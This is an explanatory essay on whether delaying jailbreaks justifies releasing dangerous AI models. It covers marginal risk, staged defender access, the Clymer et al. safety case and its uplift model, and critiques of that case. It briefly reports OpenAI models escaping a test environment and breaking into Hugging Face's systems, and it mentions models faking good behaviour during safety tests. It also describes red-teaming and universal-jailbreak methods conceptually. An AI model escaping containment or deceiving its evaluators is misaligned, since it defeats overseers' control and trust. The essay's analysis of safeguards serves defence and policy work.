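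Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026) allows the company to use "marginal risk analysis", that is, to argue that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is close to the reasoning behind the window of uplift, since the risk a model adds depends on what else is available.

If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high but relies partly on marginal analysis to go ahead anyway, it requires itself to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose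 the company's directors, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

Anthropic has committed to holding back a model that can automate AI research, as needed, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Because it covers only models that can automate AI research, it does not directly apply to hacking or weapons capabilities.

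The policy supports time-bounded release much less for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will keep its protections at least as strong over time and presents this as a plan that doesn't depend on other companies. It also keeps a fixed 2023 baseline for novel weapons, as in its 2025 safeguards report. Anthropic therefore seems to accept a moving baseline for finding software flaws but not for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people.

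GovAI cautiously supported the February rewrite. It thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not keep, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how other companies reacted. Critics of marginal analysis object that it lets every developer point to the others.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can choose when to release its model to the public, even though it can't control when rivals will catch up. Under staged access, vetted defenders get a capability first, and everyone else gets it later, behind safeguards. Defenders can use the time in between to fix flaws, and the safeguards on the public model then don't need to hold for as long.

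Suppose attackers will have an equivalent model from another source in nine months. If the developer releases its model to everyone now, the safeguards must last nine months. If only defenders have access for the first two months, the safeguards must last seven. Assume, as in the earlier example, that jailbreaks arrive at a constant rate and take 12 months on average. The two-month head start then lowers the chance of a jailbreak inside the window from about 53% to 44%, and a four-month head start lowers it to 34%. These figures assume that nobody leaks access and that attackers can't start practising on the safeguards early. They also leave out the main benefit of a head start, which is that attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

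Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos in this way, through Project Glasswing. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that partners had a head start of about two months, from April to June 2026, but that a government order soon interrupted the public release.

*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic already had models of this class in February, four months before general release. Amodei thought the wait had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. That is a real commercial sacrifice, but the head start that matters for security is the time outside defenders spent with the model, which was about half as long as the wait.

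OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which it introduced in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI says the programme is meant to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. In August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is the level above "high" on OpenAI's risk scale. It delayed Astra and, days later, gave approved defenders the less capable GPT-5.6-Cyber.

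Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue members use general-purpose models without the usual automatic screening, though the models themselves still refuse many requests. Even with Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Red members can use models like GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trains to refuse less.

OpenAI then released Astra publicly in September with some of its hacking abilities restricted, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On November 5, OpenAI announced a version tuned for security work in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and the rest were to get it later. By early December, the first group had had the model for one month.

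This order of events fits the idea of a head start less well than Glasswing does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber about two months after the public model it was built from. A good jailbreak of Astra in those two months could have given attackers some of its hacking ability before any defender had the specialised version. GPT-6 Cyber gives defenders a model that refuses less, and that advantage lasts until attackers get past the public model's restrictions or find an equivalent elsewhere.

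Early access can lead to repairs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity, and that Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. The same model wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). An attacker with unrestricted access could presumably use the model to write such exploits too.

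Staged access also means that a criminal who takes over an approved account doesn't need to jailbreak the public model. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards bring extra risk, and it controls access to Daybreak with identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys. These controls may affect how long the head start lasts more than any classifier does.

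### Who accepts the argument

Nobody appears to have published a defence of the whole argument, including its conclusion that a long enough delay is sufficient by itself. Toner values delay because it gives society time to adapt, but does not offer a rule for when a developer may release a model. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to access restrictions, so their work does not support relying on either alone.

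Anthropic comes closest to making this argument, at least in cybersecurity. It measures uplift against current tools, considers other models' abilities when deciding what to block, and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But it also uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, rather than relying only on Fable 5's classifiers to hold for long enough. OpenAI agrees with one part of the argument, that defenders should use the time before attackers catch up.

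No public release decision is known to have rested on delay alone. In its 2025 case for deploying a model under stricter weapons safeguards, Anthropic combined classifiers with monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and a plan for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. Several of these help mainly after a safeguard has started to fail.

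## The case for counting delay only alongside monitoring and withdrawal

A developer that relies on delay alone has to forecast, before release, when a jailbreak will arrive and when the uplift will end. If either forecast is wrong, the argument includes no way to correct the mistake. A more cautious developer keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, and repairs them or withdraws the model when they begin to fail. It doesn't treat any estimate of the delay as final, and delay is useful to it because it gives it time to notice problems and act.

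Responding to breaks can help a lot even if the safeguards get no stronger. In the earlier example, the rate of discovery is constant, the average delay is 12 months and the window of uplift is 6 months. If the developer does nothing after a break, attackers get an average of about five and a half weeks of unprotected access within the window, counting cases with no break as zero. If the developer repairs each break a month after it appears, and the repaired safeguards are as strong as before, the average falls to just under two weeks. An attacker whose plan takes months would complete only part of it in that time.

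Clymer and colleagues set out what appears to be the most detailed public version of this argument in May 2025. They wrote an example safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step, for an imaginary developer whose model would help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They describe such a safety case as an ongoing process "rather than a one-time certification".

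### Measuring the attacker's effort

The hypothetical developer has to show that its model adds less expected harm than some threshold, which it could measure in deaths or money per year. The attackers in the example are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as an attempt only if it takes a novice more than two weeks.

The developer trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks identities, and bans users who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

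To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a plausible attack. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled.

The shape of these curves matters as well as their height. One red-teamer might need a day of fresh work for each request. Another might make no progress for two months, then find a universal jailbreak and complete every request in an afternoon. Both may take the same total time, but other people could copy the second red-teamer's jailbreak.

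Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team at least as dangerous as the attackers. Its members can answer the requests in any order, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. They can search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The developer hires them for their skill, pays a bonus for results, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members may not own shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain from a test that cleared the model for release.

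Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend much of their time opening accounts, and the results would be noisier. In the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by looking for ways past the identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that a red team can't try.

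A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in the set before the next daily retraining. A novice who can act on only a few answers a day would get those few, and might then find that the jailbreak no longer worked. To account for this difference, the developer in the example retrains during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

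Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them with a smooth trendline. This may be difficult with real data. For example, only four people got through all of Anthropic's public challenge, so the far end of such a curve would be based on very few people.

### From effort to expected harm

Hours of red-teaming are hard to interpret on their own. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, an attacker has no reason to bother. Most cases will be less clear, so Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that turns the red team's curves into an estimate of harm. It has these inputs:

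| Symbol | Meaning | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| H | Average damage per successful attempt (D in the paper) | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How attempts are distributed by the time t that attackers invest | Threat experts |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
| p₁(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected model | Threat experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
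| Q | Requests per day that a novice would make of the unprotected model | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team |

Write pₛ(t) for the chance of success with the protected model. The yearly risk without the model, the yearly risk with the protected model, and the uplift are then:

R₀ = aH ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

Rₛ = aH ∫ pₛ(t) f(t) dt

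U = Rₛ − R₀

Each integral is the average chance of success across attempts of all lengths. The paper's formula for R₀ has p₁ where its definitions require p₀, which is almost certainly a mistake. As printed, the formula would compare the protected model with the unprotected one, and the uplift could never be above zero.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. The average chance of success is 1% with no assistant, 1.2% with the protected model and 5% with the unprotected one. The protected model then adds 20 × $1 billion × 0.2%, or $40 million, in expected damage a year, while the unprotected model would add $800 million. If the threshold is $100 million a year, the developer may release the model with its safeguards but not without them.

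The missing piece is pₛ. Nobody can observe it directly, so the developer calculates it from the other curves, using the paper's equation 4:

pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time an attacker would need to make r requests of the unprotected model, and E(r) is the time that safeguards add. The equation assumes that safeguards delay the attacker but don't reduce the eventual chance of success. Suppose a plan needs 60 requests and a novice makes two a day, so the requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 120 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

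Delay reduces risk because many attackers give up in the meantime. If they drop out at a constant rate and last 60 days on average, 61% are still trying on day 30 but only 14% on day 120. The benefit therefore depends heavily on f(t), the attackers' patience. The extra 90 days would hardly deter a group prepared to work for years.

The benefit also depends on how the 90 days are spread. If every request takes another day and a half of evasion, the attacker gets the 20th answer on day 40 instead of day 10. If all 90 days go into finding a universal jailbreak, the attacker then works at full speed and gets the 20th answer on day 100. Once the finder publishes the jailbreak, E(r) drops to almost nothing for everyone else, and pₛ returns to p₁. A curve measured before release is valid only until that publication, which is the main reason to keep measuring.

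The uplift model makes six assumptions:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would of an unprotected model.
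6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but say the developer can make all of them conservative. For example, a model that led more people to attempt an attack, or made a successful attack more destructive, would break the fourth assumption, but the developer could allow for this by choosing higher values of a and H. The average depends only on each attempt's own chance of success, so independence matters less for it than for the risk of an unusually bad year in which many attackers share one jailbreak. The sixth assumption seems to fit a chatbot better than an agent that can work through hundreds of steps unattended.

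### Watching the risk after release

The developer in the example follows three policies. It tests the model and its safeguards before release and withholds the model if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testing while the model is available, using red-teamers who may spend months on a single approach and who buy jailbreaks on the dark web if attackers could do the same. When the risk predicted from a test exceeds the threshold, the developer has one month to bring the estimate back down by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

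Testing has to continue after release because release changes the risk. Far more people can attack a public model than worked on the red team, and some of them will share what they find. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, suggests that a programme that rewards people for reporting jailbreaks could give the developer the continuous signal of risk it needs.

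The one-month limit is the grace period. Clymer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary and ask how a developer could tell whether it was short enough. To answer this, they simulate a disaster in which a universal jailbreak becomes available on a chosen day. The simulation generates misuse attempts that start at random times after release. They run it many times and record how the yearly risk changes.

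When a universal jailbreak appears, the simulation credits attackers who are already partway through with their progress so far, then moves them at the speed of the unprotected model. For example, the attacker who needs 60 answers and loses a day and a half to evasion on each has 30 answers by day 60, which would have taken 15 days without safeguards. If the jailbreak appears that day, the other 30 answers take only 15 more days, and the attacker finishes on day 75 instead of day 120.

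Risk rises gradually after the jailbreak appears because attackers still need time to complete their work. In the published run, it crossed the threshold three months later and eventually levelled off at a higher rate. The one-month grace period fell well within those three months.

The three months came from example parameters chosen to show how the method works and are not an estimate for any real model or threat. With other parameters, the crossing could come within days or not at all.

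The result also depends on three other assumptions. The first is that once the safeguards fail, the model behaves exactly like the unprotected one. This is probably too pessimistic, since real jailbreaks often make answers worse. The second is that an attacker's speed depends only on the progress made so far and on the model available. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. This seems the most doubtful, because a widely reported jailbreak could attract people who had been waiting for one, and risk would then rise faster than in the simulation.

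The developer also has to notice the jailbreak. Write n for the time that takes, g for the grace period, and s for the time from the jailbreak's appearance until risk crosses the threshold. The developer is quick enough if

n + g < s

If the repair takes a full month of the simulation's three, the developer has less than two months to notice the rising risk. Clymer and colleagues are not quite consistent about when the repair month starts. In their central claim it starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but in a footnote the month covers both noticing and repairing. The difference is small if someone posts the jailbreak online, but could be decisive if a few attackers keep it to themselves.

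This condition replaces D > W, the requirement that the jailbreak delay outlast the window of uplift. The developer doesn't have to forecast when the first jailbreak will arrive or when open-weight models will catch up, but does have to know how fast attackers would use a jailbreak and be able to act within weeks. Clymer and colleagues recommend running drills of the response before release.

Strong safeguards still matter under this condition. They keep risk low in ordinary months and make emergencies rarer. They also slow attackers, so fewer are close to finishing when the safeguards fail.

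### How the claims fit together

Clymer and colleagues arrange all this as a tree of claims, in which the lower ones support those above:

| Claim | What the developer has to show | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The model does not raise the risk of a class of harms above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
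| C2 | With safeguards in place and the policies followed, risk from that route stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | The developer's own policies |
| C2.2 | Its tests give a cautious upper limit on risk one month ahead | Red-teaming, the ban test, the uplift model and the simulation |
| C2.3 | That limit is below the threshold now | The current estimate |
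| C3 | The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the model is available | The developer's commitments, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The argument works one month at a time. If the upper limit for the coming month is below the threshold, the developer can leave the model available. If a new test puts the limit above the threshold, the developer still has a month to act before the danger arrives. The limit has to allow for the safeguards failing suddenly and completely. A developer who meets this demanding standard has shown that even a total failure tomorrow would leave enough time to respond.

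The most detailed evidence in the tree is for C2.2. The developer has to show that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, that the safeguards tested are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the red-teamers are more competent than novices. It must also show that the model behaves in testing as it does in use, and is not hiding what it would do for real users. On this last point, the paper relies partly on a 2025 judgement that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need to recheck this for every new model.

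Elsewhere the support is often just "expert assessment" of whether the requests are representative, the parameters are cautious, and the six assumptions err on the safe side. That may be the best anyone can do for an attack that has never happened, but the result, however precise it looks, is only as reliable as those judgements.

C2.1 is weak in a different way, because its only evidence is the developer's promise to act. As the argument's final safeguard, the developer must restrict access to a product that earns it money, possibly without proof that anyone has been harmed. The uplift model can show that a month is short enough, but not that the developer will act within that time.

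### Harms that leave no time to react

Clymer and colleagues list three kinds of threat for which their argument is hard to make. Some harms follow within days of a successful jailbreak, so a developer who takes a month to respond will be too late. They leave these fast threats as an open question.

Some harmful tasks require only a few requests to the model. The time-bounded argument relies on attackers having to evade the safeguards repeatedly over weeks while the developer monitors use. If a single answer is enough, the attacker may finish before there is any pattern to detect.

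Some threats have so many routes to harm that no set of test requests can represent them all. The developer could instead test a stand-in that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as a malware task that closely resembles ordinary programming. If red-teamers can't get the model to help even with that, it probably won't help with harder cases either, but the developer needs evidence for this inference.

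Cyberattacks can have all three features, since one new flaw may be enough, attackers can exploit it quickly, and they have a huge amount of software to search. The safety case fits a slow, multi-stage weapons project much better, and the paper's formulas were written with a pathogen in mind. The approach is therefore strongest for the threat where a mistake would do the most harm.

Damage estimates are uncertain even for slow threats, and Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In the invented example, the protected AI model adds $40 million of expected damage a year, below the threshold of $100 million. If there are twice as many attempts and each success does twice as much damage, the added damage is $160 million and the release is no longer acceptable. Experts could easily be wrong by that much about events with so little history.

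A developer could choose very cautious numbers, but the paper warns that such tests may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. It still holds that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for comparing options, such as whether faster patching would reduce risk more than stricter identity checks. It is much less convincing when the decision depends on a threshold and the estimate is close to it.

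The same formulas can also account for society's own preparations. Stronger defences make attacks fail more often, which lowers p₀ and p₁, and better recovery lowers H. Both reduce risk even if the jailbreak works perfectly and the developer never notices it.

### The developers' version

Monitoring and access control are already standard practice. GovAI lists them as the two safeguards that developers apply at deployment, alongside measures taken in training and testing. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their approach as "defense in depth", in which several imperfect layers are combined so that one can stop what another misses.

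Anthropic stated the idea most clearly on June 12, 2026, the day the US government ordered it to suspend foreign access to Fable 5. Because it expected universal jailbreaks eventually, Anthropic had aimed to make them very difficult to produce and to keep other jailbreaks narrow. It also used monitoring meant to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down. In the uplift model, the added difficulty raises E(r) and the monitoring shortens n.

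Anthropic claimed that this strategy made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper similarly tries to make a protected model no riskier than a less capable model without protection, but has to support the comparison with an estimate of expected harm. In its statement, Anthropic instead mainly cites thousands of hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

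On June 30, the day before it restored access, Anthropic said it and its safety partners wanted to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious users could exploit them. It was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so in that case the response would start after the harm had begun.

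Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The records are meant to help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters block. Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data, and that the requirement has real drawbacks with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was offering business customers protections that it called equivalent to keeping no data, while still letting it police misuse.

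Thirty days of records can cover a whole attempt that lasts two or three weeks. If an attacker needed 120 days, as in the earlier example, at most a quarter of the work would be on record at any time, unless Anthropic kept suspicious traffic for longer. A slower attack gives a developer more time to react, but each month of records contains less of the pattern.

OpenAI set out its own layers in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. It wrote the document after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The document therefore covers misuse by customers, but much of it concerns what a model might do by itself.

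OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for anything the other layers miss. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene.

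The balance between layers changes as a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. A public model has to reach the internet and its users, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on classifiers, and on investigations after the fact. In these investigations, AI agents and human reviewers look for people misusing the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier that judges one conversation at a time can't do. 日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI counts its vetted-access programmes, including Daybreak, among the protections that keep strong capabilities away from attackers.

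A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, and outside parties test the most capable models before public release. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This resembles the first policy that Clymer and colleagues describe, under which a developer withholds any model that fails its tests.

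OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and it automatically stops the most advanced research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. But it covers research jobs, where no customers depend on the model. Withdrawing a public model is a harder decision, and a fast switch doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a problem or to agree that it is serious enough to justify withdrawal.

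OpenAI has also endorsed safety cases as a goal, calling them an "aspirational north star" in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines acknowledge that it would be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. They concern the training of models rather than their misuse after release.

The developers' layers are more varied than those in the example safety case, and they protect real products. But Clymer and colleagues add a level of risk at which the developer must act and a deadline for acting. Anthropic's two June statements contain neither for Fable 5. Outsiders can see from the statements that the company intends to respond quickly, but they can't tell in advance when it would consider a response overdue.

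## The case against resting release on delay

Two groups reject the time-bounded argument for opposite reasons. One thinks a few months' delay is far too little protection against a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The other thinks safeguards slow defenders more than attackers, so the delay does more harm than good. They disagree partly because the first group mostly worries about biological weapons, while the second writes almost entirely about hacking.

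### When one early break is enough

Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, whereas a company can usually recover from a cyberattack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI-enabled biological weapons as unique because they replicate themselves and because attack and defence have such unequal costs. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

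For a harm like this, the tolerable chance of failure, ε, has to be tiny. Other industries set numerical limits for failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

Suppose a regulator allowed each AI release a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. As in the earlier examples, the window of uplift is six months and jailbreaks arrive at a constant rate. If every jailbreak within that window led to catastrophe, the average delay before a jailbreak would have to be about 5,000 years. If only one in a thousand did, just under five years would be enough. No developer could demonstrate an average delay of 5,000 years, and the five-year figure depends on a fraction that nobody has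 measured.

Analysts can't estimate that fraction from history either. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can't assign probabilities to AI catastrophes because they can't list the possible ones. People also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. *No More, No Less* (2026) adds that a small risk in each conversation grows quickly when more than a billion people use language models. It says the danger is that a model can explain existing information step by step to someone without years of training.

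There are two good replies to this objection. First, turning such information into a pathogen still takes laboratory skill, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges, so most jailbreaks would probably not produce one. Second, the objection could rule out every release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite and would outweigh everything else in a risk assessment.

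British safety regulation deals with this through the ALARP principle, which requires those responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This allows some dangerous activities, but it is stricter than the condition D > W in one way. A developer whose safeguards comfortably outlast the window meets that condition, but under ALARP it would still have to adopt any cheap measure that reduced the risk further.

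### Hazards that do not expire

No one can issue a fix for the human body as software makers could for Log4Shell. The pseudonymous Random Developer's Shortform makes a similar point about the security norm of telling the maker about a flaw and then, if nothing happens, telling the public. The norm depends on someone being able to repair the flaw, but many weaknesses in the physical world are impossible to repair, and others are very expensive even to reduce.

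Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, applies this to models. Mcmurchie expects that by 2035 Claude Fable 5.2 will be trivial to jailbreak, while its biological capabilities will be as deadly as they are now. A developer can retire an old hosted model, so the argument applies mainly to downloadable ones, and Mcmurchie says that an open equivalent would pose the same problem. The post is short and partly guesswork, but its central point is hard for the time-bounded argument to answer.

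Suppose attackers who have a capability pose the same yearly risk of an outbreak for the next ten years. A developer releases the first model with that capability, and its safeguards hold for the nine months until a rival publishes an unprotected equivalent. The safeguards have fully succeeded by the standard of the time-bounded argument, but they have removed only nine of the 120 months of danger, or 7.5%.

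A defender of the release would say that the other 92.5% would have come anyway, because even if the developer had withheld the model, attackers would have had the rival's model after nine months. This reply is strong if the release didn't speed up the rival. But it only justifies the developer's decision and doesn't make anyone safer. The nine months have a lasting benefit only if people use them to prepare, as Toner suggests.

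Critics who accept this can ask for protections that don't depend on a date. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorts biology questions into three tiers for its BioTIER benchmark. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) says developers should restrict a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, open a middle tier to verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for everyone. A restriction based on how dangerous a topic is can stay in place after rivals catch up. Because the top tier is narrow, keeping it closed should hinder legitimate researchers relatively little.

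Developers can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists attempts to leave sensitive data out of training, to make models unlearn virus-related knowledge, and to stop people from restoring that knowledge through further training. When these methods work, a jailbreak reveals less, even if someone finds it early.

### When every developer points to the others

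Developers who use the time-bounded argument judge each release by how much it adds to the risk others have already created. Critics think this lets the total risk grow without anyone being responsible for it.

Suppose ten developers each release a model with the same dangerous capability, and each model independently has a 10% chance of an early universal jailbreak. Attackers have a 10% chance of getting a usable model after the first release and a 65% chance after all ten. But the tenth release adds less than 4 percentage points, because attackers would probably have broken one of the other nine. Counting only the risk that each release adds therefore makes the tenth look the least harmful, even though its safeguards are as weak as the first's.

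Small steps have a similar effect. In an earlier example, one model raised an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 10%. Eight successive models that each add one percentage point produce the same increase, and a rule that no model may add more than two points would allow all of them. David Scott Krueger's *marginal risk is bs* makes this complaint and argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

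*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes two ways standards could erode. In a race to the bottom, one careless developer prompts the others to weaken their safeguards all at once. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, each developer adds an amount of risk that seems too small to matter, and nobody notices the total. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

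They also give three conditions that must hold if a developer is to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse:

- Attackers know that the rival's model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. These conditions also affect when the window of uplift closes. An attacker who doesn't know about an open-weight model, or can't run it, still gains something from a jailbroken hosted one, so the window may stay open for some time after an equivalent open-weight model appears.

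Part of the collective argument is overstated. Krueger reasoned that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. After a commenter offered a counter-calculation, Krueger conceded that this can overstate one developer's contribution, because several developers can each be sufficient to cause the same disaster. The exchange was about AI systems that escape human control, but the same applies to misuse. An attacker needs only one working model, so the risks from different developers don't simply add up. They overlap even more if one jailbreak works on several models.

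Marginal accounting also has legitimate uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says it helps keep restrictions in proportion to the risk, but warns that small increases in risk, repeated indefinitely, could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds little risk if it only duplicates what is already cheap and accessible, but cautions that a comparison made on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow.

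The objection therefore seems strongest as advice to regulators, because one company can't lower the combined risk much by holding back alone, but a regulator can set a limit for all of them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. It also recommends that they be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

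### Who chooses the estimates

A developer that justifies release by delay estimates both D and W itself, often chooses ε as well, and earns money if the result favours release. Small changes to each number could turn a refusal into an approval without any single change looking dishonest.

Safety engineers have met this problem before. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now call a case "paper safety" when it merely approves a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI could become paper safety too. Developers tend to write them once a model is finished, to show that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and testing is only part of the evidence.

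Feakins and colleagues write mainly about models that might deceive their developers, but their criticism also applies to delay. The time-bounded argument takes the hazardous model as given and addresses how long the protections around it will last. A safety engineer would first ask whether the developer could have built a less hazardous one. The version by Clymer and colleagues partly answers this objection, because its developer keeps testing after release, but it deals much less with choices made in training.

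AI developers also largely decide for themselves how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they can change their minds. Feakins and colleagues say that in established industries, regulators, users and developers should all have a part in that decision. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety frameworks, describes a framework that originally ruled out releasing any "high" risk model. A later version allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower. The developer disclosed the change, and the new rule may well be reasonable, but it makes release depend on the developer's own judgement of its safeguards.

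Outside reviewers can check a developer's risk assessment. In May 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report that had found a very low risk of catastrophe from automated AI research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. This is only partly reassuring for a time-bounded release, since evidence that emerges after release may come too late to prevent the harm.

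The criticism is that the public has little reason to trust a narrow margin between D and W when the company that benefits has calculated both. The developers' estimates may still be right. Developers know their models best, and Feakins and colleagues think developers' tests could form an important part of a sound safety case.

### Safeguards that slow the wrong people

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks developers should worry less about how long the blocks last and more about whom they stop. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means,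 so a better model adds less to what they can do.

Saxe also doubts that blocking a hosted model keeps much from attackers. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can strip out their safety training and train them further for hacking, so attackers are unlikely to rely on a hosted service where a dedicated team is watching for them. Saxe therefore wants developers to make advanced hacking capabilities widely available in hosted models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Defenders could then find bugs faster and fix the neglected problems that let most attackers in, such as out-of-date software and accounts with too many privileges.

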